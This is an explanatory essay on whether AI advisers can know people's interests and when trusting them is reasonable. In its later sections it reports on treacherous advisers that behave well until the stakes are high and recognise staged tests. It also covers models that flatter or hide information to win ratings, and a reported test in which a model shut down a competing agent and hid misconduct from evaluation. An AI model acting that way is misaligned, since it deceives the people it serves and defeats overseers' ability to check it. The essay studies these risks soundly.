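A realistic account is probably longer, though this is a conjecture, because it has to specify the man's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account would have to give the size of every such effect. The problem of reversal is better supported, because making the man want the opposite and choose in the opposite way adds almost nothing to an account's length. We therefore can't tell his real wants from their exact opposite by preferring the simpler account.

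### What people assume about one another

Yet people judge one another's wants every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative" assumptions that they could not have learned from behaviour alone. One might be that hardly anyone consistently does the opposite of what would get them what they want. That rules out the second account of the wine drinker, but it doesn't show whether he enjoys wine or drinks it out of habit, which he might want advice about. The assumptions also vary between people. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, some participants changed their minds about which of two choices was rational after the researchers argued for one of them.

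The machine could ask the man what he wants, and it would only have to assume that people usually mean what they say. It needs that assumption because speech is also behaviour, so the second account could be extended to say that he reports his wants backwards. Language models have a further advantage over the programs of 2017. They learned from an enormous amount of text in which people explain, excuse and criticise one another, so they have probably absorbed most of the shared assumptions without anyone having to write them down. For everyday wants, the theorem therefore seems to matter little in practice. This training helps less where people disagree or are mistaken, because the models learned from the disagreements and mistakes too.

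Biology offers another kind of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has strong cards, Bob has been playing very confidently, and she decides to stay in. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that he will probably win. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code to see whether she used the cards or Bob's behaviour to decide. Brains have no labelled variables, so a neuroscientist would first have to find out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob, which in practice would probably mean asking Alice.

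Later research suggests that a program's assumptions about how people choose need to be fairly accurate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a program with the wrong model can make large errors about what people want, and that a better model reduces these errors.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a program could even detect that someone is biased. Suppose the wine drinker recognises every good bottle but mistakes 40 percent of the bad ones for good. If half of a merchant's bottles are good, he will come to believe that 70 percent are (50 + 0.4 × 50). An observer who sees only where he shops can't distinguish him from a man with perfect taste whose merchants sell better wine. The paper proves that in such a case no method based on his choices alone beats guessing, however long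 it runs.

An experiment can sometimes settle the matter. Suppose the man has confirmation bias, so that the more he trusts a merchant, the more readily he excuses a bad bottle. The adviser could make him buy his next dozen bottles from his favourite merchant and secretly ensure that all of them are bad. A man without the bias would then switch merchants, while this one would stay. The test would miss a man whose only fault is that he fails to appreciate some good bottles, because he would notice each bad one just as a perfect taster would. Biechy and colleagues describe a gentler version that never overrides the man's choices, but it still involves spoiling some of his dinners to learn about him.

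### Words and feelings

Even sincere answers about what people want can mislead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often construct their preferences from their values and reasons when a question comes up, instead of recalling preferences they already had. If so, a woman who says on Monday that she wants to leave her husband and on Thursday that she wants to stay may have answered accurately both times.

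*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines the same difficulty in the moral judgements that people give to train AI systems. Some participants' answers changed over time. They may have been answering carelessly, or still working out what they believed. A machine should ignore the change in the first case and follow the later answers in the second, so it has to know why the answers changed.

The questions developers ask people when training a language model are also narrow. They commonly ask which of two answers is more helpful or more truthful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that these are judgements about what makes a good answer, and that a model of them is unlikely to predict what is good for the person as a whole.

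A machine could look for perhaps more direct evidence in the retired surveyor's feelings. It could message him ten times a day to ask how he felt, or track his pulse and facial expressions. It might learn that he is happiest while playing his card game, but only a hedonist would think this settles how he should spend the next ten years. A fast pulse can accompany either fear or delight, so the machine would still need him to say which he felt.

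People's preferences also adapt to what is available to them, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, citing the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. A woman who has lived for years with a bullying husband may say she is content because she has stopped expecting anything better.

### Digital twins

Researchers have recently tested whether a language model can act as a person's "digital twin" and answer questions as she would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI voice program interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to imitate that person on the General Social Survey, a questionnaire about politics, religion, family and trust in institutions. The participants answered the survey themselves, then did so again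 two weeks later. In 2024 the twins matched people's answers 85 percent as well as the people matched themselves. The researchers have since revised the study using Claude Opus 5.5, a model from 2026:

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts, such as age and race | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
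| Interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best twins therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between giving everybody the most common answer and matching people as well as they matched themselves. When the researchers deleted 80 percent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

The twins did much worse at predicting what people did when money was at stake. Participants played five games in which they could, for example, share money with a stranger or keep it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed twins missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, slightly more than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions. The twins tended to play more like someone trying to maximise earnings than the real people did.

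Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, with 19 studies of 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions about themselves. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. They scored accuracy by how close the digital twin's answer was to the person's, so if the twin answered 6 and the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, the twin scored 0.83.

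Twins with all the personal information scored 0.748 on average. Twins with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference too small to be statistically significant, and a model with no information about the person scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629. The full information helped more with predicting which people would score higher than others, but the correlation between twins and people was only about 0.20, roughly the same as between height and intelligence.

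An earlier study of 2,058 people had made this kind of twin look much better. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives its accuracy as about 0.72, or 0.88 relative to people's own consistency. Such a figure means little without a comparison. If most people score close to 3.5 on a five-point scale of friendliness, a model that gives everyone 3.5 will have a small average error without distinguishing one person from another. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that most models inferring personality from people's writing stayed close to general expectations about how people score. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but even it had only limited success.

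Park and colleagues checked their revised twins for the same fault. The best twins agreed with the real person 73 percent of the time and with a model given no information about the person 64 percent of the time, so they had captured something specific to the individual. Peng and colleagues asked newer and more varied questions, which may explain part of the difference, and newer models may explain some of the rest. On present evidence, twins can capture a person's social and political opinions fairly well, but her behaviour much less reliably.

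Even a twin that predicted a person's every choice would not settle whether a machine could know human interests. It would take the wine whenever the man did, and it would drink the bleach that he thought was water. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a program can predict a man's behavior perfectly, and they prove that this alone doesn't reveal what he wants. The studies also score twins by their agreement with the person, so a twin that understood her interests better than she did would lose marks for disagreeing with her.

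A good twin could still help a machine estimate what a woman's ideal adviser would want for her. The machine could give the twin new facts and ask it thousands of questions. Researchers could check some of the answers by telling the woman the same facts and seeing whether her opinion changes as predicted, but they can't check what she would want if she knew everything.

### Experiences that change the judge

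Some choices involve experiences that a person can't picture beforehand. *Transformative Experience*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of eating durian. Someone who has never tasted the fruit doesn't know what it is like or how much she would value it. Having a child is a more serious case because it also changes what she cares about. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if a person can't know what it is like until she has it and it changes what she cares about.

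In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines that you have a single chance to become a modern vampire, one that drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. Your friends and relatives have already done it, and they tell you it is fabulous. Neither their enthusiasm nor your reluctance is neutral, because they now have the tastes of vampires and you are a human who has never tried it.

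A machine with the records of ten million parents might accurately predict how satisfied a woman would say she was after having a child. Paul (2015) argues in *Transformative Choice* that a woman who doesn't know what being a parent is like can't choose rationally based on what she thinks it would be like for her. Paul (2019) describes this lack of knowledge in *Reply to Symposiasts* as a hole in her model of the decision, where the value of the experience would normally go.

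Some critics answer that a person who hasn't had an experience can rely on the testimony of people who have. That seems right for tasting durian, because she can ask people whose tastes resemble hers. But if she is deciding whether to have a child, the most relevant witnesses are people whom parenthood has already changed, and their satisfaction reflects values she doesn't yet have.

In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew reformulates decision theory for such cases. His approach treats a person's future values as uncertain, like the weather, and then weighs her present values against her future ones. Suppose a woman now values having a child at 2 and staying childless at 5, and would still value a childless life at 5 later. Records of people like her suggest an 80 percent chance that as a mother she would value having the child at 10 and a 20 percent chance that she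 would value it at −5, for an average of 7. If her future values have weight w and her present values have weight 1 − w, having a child is worth 2(1 − w) + 7w, or 2 + 5w. This exceeds the value of staying childless only if w is above 0.6.

The machine can estimate the 7, but it can't learn what w should be from data about other parents, however much it has. An adviser that gave the woman a single score would have chosen w for her, perhaps without telling her. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) warns that such a score can make a future seem more settled than it is.

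*Choosing to be changed* argues that people should consider who they take themselves to be and what their moral reasons are, as well as what an experience will be like. A woman deciding whether to adopt her orphaned niece may have a good reason to do it even if she knows very little about how motherhood will feel, and an adviser can discuss that reason with her before she decides.

### Knowledge that never reaches the machine

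In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central economic planning by pointing to a different gap in knowledge. The facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people, and many concern particular places and moments. A farmer knows which corner of a field stays wet in May, and may be able to tell from the feel of the soil when to sow without being able to explain how. Hayek thought prices solve part of this problem. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, even if they never learn why.

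An AI adviser can hold a long private conversation with each of the eleven thousand people in the valley in the same week, which no planner of Hayek's time could do. It would learn far more about what they would lose to the dam than any survey could. It would still miss things that nobody thought to mention or could put into words, and people would have a reason to exaggerate their losses if compensation depended on their answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who cite Hayek, also stress how much computation central planning requires. Decentralised arrangements such as markets can sometimes be exponentially more efficient.

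Hayek's argument counts more against a planner than against an adviser. An adviser can give a farmer information about prices and rainfall, which he can combine with what he knows about his soil. An adviser to the government lacks this advantage, because the ministers don't know the soil either.

### Advice that changes what people want

A machine that advises people, rather than only observing them, can change what they want, much as a public forecast can change the outcome it predicts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order her fast food. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should respect.

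The problem gets worse if the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health may satisfy her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. She would then eat badly and be truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have found this horrifying.

Carroll and colleagues give a numerical example of a similar case. A system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores every later one at +100. His total after three rounds is +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three rounds ahead.

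Planning less far ahead removes this incentive but creates others. A system that considers only the next click will offer clickbait, even though its users will later trust it less.

Judging everything by a person's original preferences also has problems. If Bob had already been a believer when the system learned his preferences, the system would try to keep him one. In a case Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

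Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find that each either risks encouraging influence people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. Their most careful proposal allows influence only if every self the person could become would find the result at least as good as having no assistant. Bob's two selves disagree, so the assistant must not influence him. That seems right for Bob, but the same numbers could describe a girl who hates her first month of piano lessons and loves the piano afterwards. Carroll and colleagues note that the same influence can seem desirable when a different story is attached to the same mathematics, so a machine can't distinguish good influence from bad by the numbers alone.

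*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system's success at satisfying people's stated preferences doesn't show whether it respects them or has shaped what they want. An adviser might praise the card game so warmly that the surveyor came to love it, and his later contentment would then look like proof that the advice was good. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns of the opposite failure, in which an assistant treats the preferences it has inferred as fixed and ignores changes in the user or society.

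Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine whose only aim is to satisfy an irrational person's preferences as well as possible does best by taking control away from that person, who would otherwise get in the way. They add that their mathematics doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination. Carroll and colleagues are more hopeful, because people, such as good piano teachers, manage to help others in acceptable ways without a complete theory of how to treat a changing self.

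### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems stop aiming to satisfy preferences and that a system with a particular job instead meet the standards of that job. A general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people with a stake in the matter would negotiate. As the researchers sketch it, a good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants. When two options seem incomparable, it helps the person understand both without pretending that one is better. It puts her values ahead of her momentary requests, allows those values to change without manipulating them, and may refuse to help her harm others.

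Human professionals often work this way. A divorce lawyer can serve the woman well without a theory of what makes a life good, provided she explains the options honestly, keeps confidences and doesn't secretly work for the husband. Developers can train a machine to meet such standards more directly than they can train it to serve everything that is good for a person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train machines this way when they ask people to rate answers for helpfulness or truthfulness.

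However, an assistant following these standards would need some of the knowledge they were supposed to make unnecessary. It can't put the woman's values ahead of her requests unless it knows her values, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that it would still have to learn each user's preferences. It would also have to distinguish growth from manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues found no general rule for doing so. People can also agree on bad standards. In a society that expects wives to obey their husbands, people might agree that a good assistant would always tell the woman to stay.

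No real adviser will fully know people's interests, and the proposal is probably the best available guide for advising without that knowledge. It would make an adviser more honest about its ignorance and less likely to do harm, but the woman might still get the wrong advice.

### Knowing and caring

A machine can understand a wish without aiming to grant it. A confidence trickster, for example, may understand a widow's hopes better than her children do, and use that understanding to rob her. Some people have hoped that enough intelligence would solve all of this, reasoning that a machine clever enough to be dangerous must also be clever enough to understand what people mean when they ask it to be good to them. But this reasoning doesn't establish that the machine would aim to do what they ask.

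A machine gets its first aims from its developers, who can't consult the finished machine about how to build it. They might tell an early version to adopt the goals they intended as soon as it can work them out. But they would have to make it care about following that instruction and about what they meant by it. If they got this slightly wrong, the machine might later become intelligent enough to see the mistake and still have no reason to correct it.

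Language models have made part of this task easier. They learn a great deal about human wishes from text before developers train them as assistants, so developers can build on that understanding instead of defining every human value in code. But training still has to connect that understanding to the model's aims. Carroll and colleagues point out that training on people's ratings can encourage a model to win them over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Such a model could knowingly give the woman the wrong advice because she would rate it more highly.

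## When it is reasonable to trust an adviser who knows more

Even if a machine knew what was good for the woman and aimed only at that, she would need good reason to believe it. The less someone knows about a subject, the more she needs an expert and the less able she is to tell a good one from a bad one. Plato raised this problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

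The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a layperson who relies on an expert must do so blindly, because she doesn't have the expert's reasons. Goldman (2001) pointed out in *Experts* that a novice can still have her own reasons for thinking that the expert's reasons are good. Suppose a stranger describes the passing traffic to her while her eyes are closed. She can reasonably believe him at first, but she should stop if she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold. She can learn this about him without knowing anything about the traffic.

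### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records. He was writing about human experts, and most of this evidence is weaker when the expert is a machine.

A listener can judge an argument directly if she can check its premises and see whether they support the conclusion. A novice usually can't, but she can watch how the experts respond to each other's points. If one expert rebuts every point his opponent makes and the opponent never replies, that is some evidence that the first expert knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are weak evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. They are even weaker evidence from a language model, which answers fluently whether or not the answer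 is right. A minister who asked the same model to argue for the dam and then against it would get two polished cases.

The value of agreement depends on how the experts came to agree. Let H be the claim that the dam is safe, X the event that one expert endorses H, and Y the event that a second expert does. After hearing both, the minister should multiply his odds on H by

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

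Suppose the minister starts at even odds, and the first expert endorses 80 percent of safe dams and 20 percent of unsafe ones. The first fraction is 4, so the minister's confidence rises from 50 to 80 percent. If the second expert is equally good and makes up her mind independently, the second fraction is also 4, and his confidence rises to 94 percent. But if she repeats whatever the first expert says, both parts of the second fraction are 1, and the minister should stay at 80 percent. Goldman showed that her endorsement can add nothing even if she doesn't always copy the first expert. If she follows him 40 percent of the time, whether he is right or wrong, the fraction is still 1, so even ten thousand followers like her shouldn't raise the minister's confidence.

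Developers train many different AI systems on much of the same text, with similar methods, and sometimes train one model on another's answers. An error in the shared text can turn up in all of them. Suppose a second model agrees with the first 90 percent of the time when the first has rightly endorsed a dam, and 60 percent of the time when it has wrongly endorsed one. The second fraction is only 1.5, so the minister's confidence should rise from 80 to about 86 percent. Disagreement between such models can be more useful to him. If one calls the dam safe and the other calls it unsafe, he knows that at least one is wrong, even if he knows nothing about dams.

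Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about copied opinions isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. There does seem to be an exception when the followers chose their guru carefully. If they are good judges of gurus, their number is evidence that he is reliable, even though they copy all his opinions. This exception is little help with AI models, which don't choose the text they learn from.

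Credentials also depend on other experts. A medical degree means that people who already knew medicine examined the doctor. A model can sit the same examinations, and good results are evidence of what it knows. But no person could set such an examination for an adviser that knew more than any human being, though perhaps another machine could. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude, one of the company's own models, of Anthropic's assessment of whether its models might cause a catastrophe. The review may contain useful criticism, but it isn't an independent credential. Examinations also test knowledge rather than good will, so a dishonest adviser can pass them.

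Evidence about interests is often easier to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The woman can likewise ask whether the firm behind her adviser takes commissions from divorce lawyers. She can't easily find out whether training has given the model aims that nobody intended, and the firm may not know either. A bias shared by a whole field is especially hard to notice, because the experts who might point it out have it too. If every developer trains models on the ratings of users who enjoy flattery, she won't discover the flattery by comparing models.

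Distrust of other people is no substitute for such evidence, but it seems to influence whom people choose as a guide. In an experiment with 55 Colombian students, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) found that those who trusted other people less chose an AI guide more often.

Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. She can judge it without being an expert herself, because some claims that she can't assess now will be easy to check later. Ordinary people in 2000 couldn't work out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell when it is working again.

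An adviser is unlikely to guess correctly by luck when a question has many possible answers, as when a doctor chooses one medicine out of tens of thousands. With yes-or-no questions, a good record may be due to luck if somebody picked it out of many afterwards. Among a million programs that answer by tossing a coin, about one will get twenty questions right in a row, and its owner could truthfully advertise that record.

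A machine can quickly build up a track record on floods or repairs, but not on the woman's marriage, because she will never see how the choice she didn't make would have turned out. A track record also applies only to a particular model, which the company may replace before she next needs advice.

### What twenty successes prove

Suppose the ministers think there is an 80 percent chance that their adviser is honest and always right, a 10 percent chance that it is mediocre and right 70 percent of the time, and a 10 percent chance that it is treacherous and gives true advice until the stakes are high, then lies. They check twenty pieces of its everyday advice, and all are correct.

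By Bayes' rule, the ministers should multiply the probability of each kind of adviser by the chance that such an adviser would have got all twenty right, then rescale the results to add up to 100 percent. An honest or treacherous adviser was certain to get all twenty right, while a mediocre one had a chance of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008.

| Checked successes | Honest | Mediocre | Treacherous |
|---|---|---|---|
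| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 87.3% | 1.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 88.6% | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| 20 | 88.9% | 0.01% | 11.1% |

The ministers can now almost rule out a mediocre adviser. But a treacherous one has become slightly more likely, because treachery gains a share of the probability that mediocrity has lost. Another million everyday successes would leave the probability of treachery at 11.1 percent. The odds of honesty against treachery were 8 to 1 at the start, and everyday successes can't change them, because an honest adviser and a treacherous one would produce the same record. A benevolent adviser prepared to lie once for a good reason, as in Wielenberg's argument about God, would also produce that record.

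A long record can show that an adviser knows the facts without making its good will any less doubtful, as with the voice that predicted the farmer's hailstorms. How much this doubt matters depends on the decision. Suppose the ministers would gain 1 by following honest advice and lose L by following treacherous advice. Following the adviser is then worthwhile only if L is less than 8.

The 10 percent is invented, and ministers who started with one in a million could rely on the adviser for nearly everything. But they can't determine the right starting figure from the adviser's record. They need evidence that would probably differ between an honest adviser and a treacherous one. For example, they could stage decisions that only look momentous. If each staged decision had a 50 percent chance of fooling a treacherous adviser into lying, five passed tests would reduce the chance of treachery from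 11 percent to about 0.4 percent. If a treacherous adviser always recognised the staging, even a thousand passed tests would not change the estimate.

AI developers have this problem with real models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that nobody can test a model in every situation, and that a model may notice a test and change its behaviour. Test settings that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. But OpenAI found that models that often try to work out what a test measures respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, and that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use too. This is some evidence that good behaviour in tests carries over to ordinary work, but it is much weaker evidence about how a model would handle a rare decision on which a great deal depends.

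Anthropic's August 2026 report covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It expected little harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the kind a treacherous adviser would have, but listed as a limitation that this kind might be harder to find and more harmful than it expected. According to the Japanese news site ITmedia, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" in February to "low". In tests designed to bring out bad behaviour, its model Mythos 5 had shut down a competing agent and hidden some of its own misconduct from evaluation.

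METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe had been low as of July. Their main reason was that the models had limited abilities, rather than that safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

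The main reason for reassurance, limited abilities, would not apply to a perfect adviser. The review was also fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data and could remove non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed any. Someone who can't inspect a model herself has better reason to rely on reviewers who have seen the evidence and can say whether the company made them leave anything out.

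### Trusting an adviser with every decision

Even if the ministers are sure that the adviser is honest, they still have to decide how to use its opinions. The standard rule in formal philosophy, called Reflection, is to adopt the expert's probabilities as your own once you learn them.

This rule fails for modest experts, who are not certain that they deserve to be followed. For example, an adviser may not be sure what its own best estimates are. If the ministers learned exactly what those estimates were and adopted all the adviser's opinions, they would also become unsure what the estimates were, even though they had just learned them. A popular replacement avoids this contradiction but is too weak, because it lets people defer to someone they regard as an anti-expert.

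*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision with that person's opinions instead of your own, which it calls total trust. Formally, total trust requires that, for any quantity and any number t, if you learn only that the expert's estimate is at least t, your own estimate is then also at least t.

Suppose the ministers think there is a 30 percent chance that the valley will flood this week. They expect their adviser to behave as follows:

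| Chance of flood it announces | How often it announces this | How often a flood follows |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 90% |
| 20% | 75% | 10% |

They can evacuate the valley for 4 million, or leave people there and lose 10 million if it floods. On their own estimate, staying has an expected cost of 3 million, so they would stay. If they use the adviser's probabilities, they will evacuate when it announces 80 percent and stay when it announces 20. The expected cost is then 0.25 × 4, or 1 million, for evacuations and 0.75 × 0.1 × 10, or 0.75 million, for floods when they stay, which totals 1.75 million instead of 3 million.

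When the adviser announces an 80 percent chance of a flood, the ministers expect one nine times in ten, so they don't think its numbers are exactly right. Yet for any cost of evacuating and any loss from a flood, they do at least as well by deciding with its probability as with their own. They can therefore trust an adviser that is underconfident in this way without adopting its probabilities as their own beliefs.

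Overconfidence is worse. Suppose the adviser said 99 percent instead of 80 in the same weeks, and an evacuation cost 9.5 million. Acting on its probabilities would cost 3.125 million on average, while ignoring it and staying would still cost 3 million. The ministers might be right to use this adviser for most decisions, but they couldn't trust it completely.

Dorst and colleagues also showed that total trust is equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own. One measure of accuracy is the average squared gap between the announced probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a flood and 0 for no flood, so a lower score is better. The ministers expect a score of 0.21 from their own estimate of 30 percent and 0.10 from the original adviser's estimates.

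Total trust covers every decision, which is more than most people need from an expert. The ministers can trust the adviser about floods without trusting it about marriages. They also decide how bad each outcome would be, so if they value the villagers' homes at nothing, they will make a terrible decision even with perfect probabilities. The definition concerns the opinions that people actually receive, and a treacherous adviser might have the best estimates in the country but announce different ones.

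### Replacing one's own reasons

Some philosophers think that a person who recognises an authority should stop weighing the matter herself. Joseph Raz developed this view for authorities that tell people what to do. He held that an authority is normally legitimate if people would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by working those reasons out themselves. Its directive then replaces their own reasons instead of being added to them. For example, two traders might ask an arbitrator to consider the arguments on both sides of a dispute and decide it. If they then weighed the same arguments again to decide whether to obey, they would defeat the purpose of going to him.

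Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief. She argues that when an authority believes something, I have a reason to believe it too, and this reason replaces my other reasons. If the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had the same sort of reason to believe the opposite.

Suppose an adviser answers 95 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, an engineer answers 70 percent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 32 percent of questions, and the adviser will be right in 89 percent of those cases. If the engineer can't tell when the adviser is wrong and overrules it in a random half of their disagreements, her accuracy will be 82.5 percent, compared with 95 percent if she always follows it.

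On the same numbers, she also has a reason to keep her own opinion in mind, because she can use it to judge how likely the adviser is to be right. The adviser is right about 98 percent of the time when they agree and about 89 percent when they disagree. If she has to act immediately, she should act on its answer in both cases, but when they disagree she has more reason to delay or to pay for another survey.

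Another objection is that a person who has replaced all her reasons has no way left to recognise an absurd instruction. If a trusted doctor prescribes fifty times the normal dose, the patient should use whatever she knows about medicine. Raz suggests one way to allow for this, by distinguishing clear mistakes from great ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong, even if the error is small. A total that is wrong by thousands may look normal until somebody repeats the addition. People could overrule an authority only for clear mistakes, which they can spot without redoing its work. This would protect the patient from the absurd dose, but not the ministers from a large, well-hidden error in a flood model.

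Nick Bostrom has proposed that people should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs would probably be truer than theirs on most topics. Philosophers who share Eisikovits and Feldman's worry about losing practical wisdom have suggested a weaker rule, epistemic heed, which says that people should reason for themselves as much as possible while paying careful attention to the machine's opinion. An engineer following this rule would form her own judgement first, try to understand the data behind the machine's answer, and lean towards the machine where it was clearly superior.

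A critic can object that heeding correct advice instead of deferring to it is wasted work, because it doesn't make the advice any more correct. Defenders compare heeding to walking somewhere when a car would be faster, which people do because walking is good for them. The comparison is weaker when other people bear the consequences, as with the official who decides about somebody else's loan or the engineer whose practice delays a flood warning. When the machine is clearly superior and nobody can follow its reasoning, a person who heeds it will do the same thing as a person who defers to it. The rule then affects how much she practises but not which advice she takes, and she still needs a good reason to think that the machine is honest.

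### Taking a moral view on someone's word

Most people will take a drug because a doctor recommends it, but many would find it odd to adopt a moral view on the same basis. Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat and then realises that it raises moral questions. She asks a reliable friend instead of thinking about them herself. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

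Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why it is wrong and to work out what follows in similar cases. She may not know whether eating eggs or wearing leather shoes is wrong too. And if eating meat is wrong because animals suffer, she isn't responding to that suffering when she turns down a steak. Hills thinks this makes Eleanor's act less praiseworthy, even though it is right.

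Sarah McGrath reasons that if there are moral facts, some people presumably know them better than others, and it should be as reasonable to defer to those people as to a doctor. She regards the apparent oddness of doing so as a puzzle for anyone who believes in moral facts. One difference she discusses is that people can check a weather forecaster by looking out of the window, but they have no comparable independent way to check a supposed moral expert. Without such a check, a machine can't build a track record on moral questions as it can on floods.

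Enoch, who criticised the idea of letting an idealised self decide what is good for people, defends deferring to others on moral questions. In his example, a man tends to support his country's wars when they begin and later thinks he was wrong, while his friend has repeatedly judged them better. Enoch argues that when the next war begins, the man should defer to his friend, because this reduces the risk that he will support a serious injustice. Insisting on his own judgement so that he could understand the matter for himself would expose other people to that risk for the sake of his own moral achievement. Enoch agrees that something is missing when a person defers, but thinks it matters less than avoiding the wrong.

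This seems right when other people would suffer from the mistake, provided the person has grounds for thinking that the adviser judges better. It is less persuasive for the woman. If she stays with her husband only because a machine told her that her promise still binds her, she may be doing the right thing, but she couldn't tell him why she stayed. She can avoid some of this problem by deferring only about facts, such as how his illness is likely to progress, and deciding for herself what she owes him. Ministers can likewise accept a flood forecast but judge for themselves how much electricity would justify taking people's homes.

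Enoch's example also suggests a partial answer to McGrath. The man can check his friend's judgements against the views he reaches later, when he is calmer and better informed. The woman could check the machine's moral advice in the same way, by recording it and returning to it some years later. But if she kept talking to the machine during those years, her later agreement, like the surveyor's contentment with his card game, might only show that it had changed her values.

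## Checking advice one could not have produced

Advice is checkable if the person who receives it can test it with less work than finding the answer alone would take. For example, a locksmith might need weeks to find a safe's six-digit combination among a million possibilities, but if an adviser tells her the combination, she can try it in five seconds. The safe opens only if the combination is right, whoever the adviser is and whatever its goals. She doesn't need to rely on the adviser's track record, and even an adviser without good will can be useful to her.

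### Questioning an adviser who may lie

Most answers are harder to test than the combination to a lock. In 1985 computer scientists began to study how a weak checker could test a claim by questioning a more powerful party that might lie. László Babai named the checker Arthur and the other party Merlin, after the legend of King Arthur. Arthur is an ordinary computer with limited time and a coin to toss, while Merlin has unlimited computing power. An honest Merlin must be able to convince Arthur of a true claim, and no Merlin may have more than a small chance of convincing him of a false one. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced a similar scheme in the same year and called it an interactive proof.

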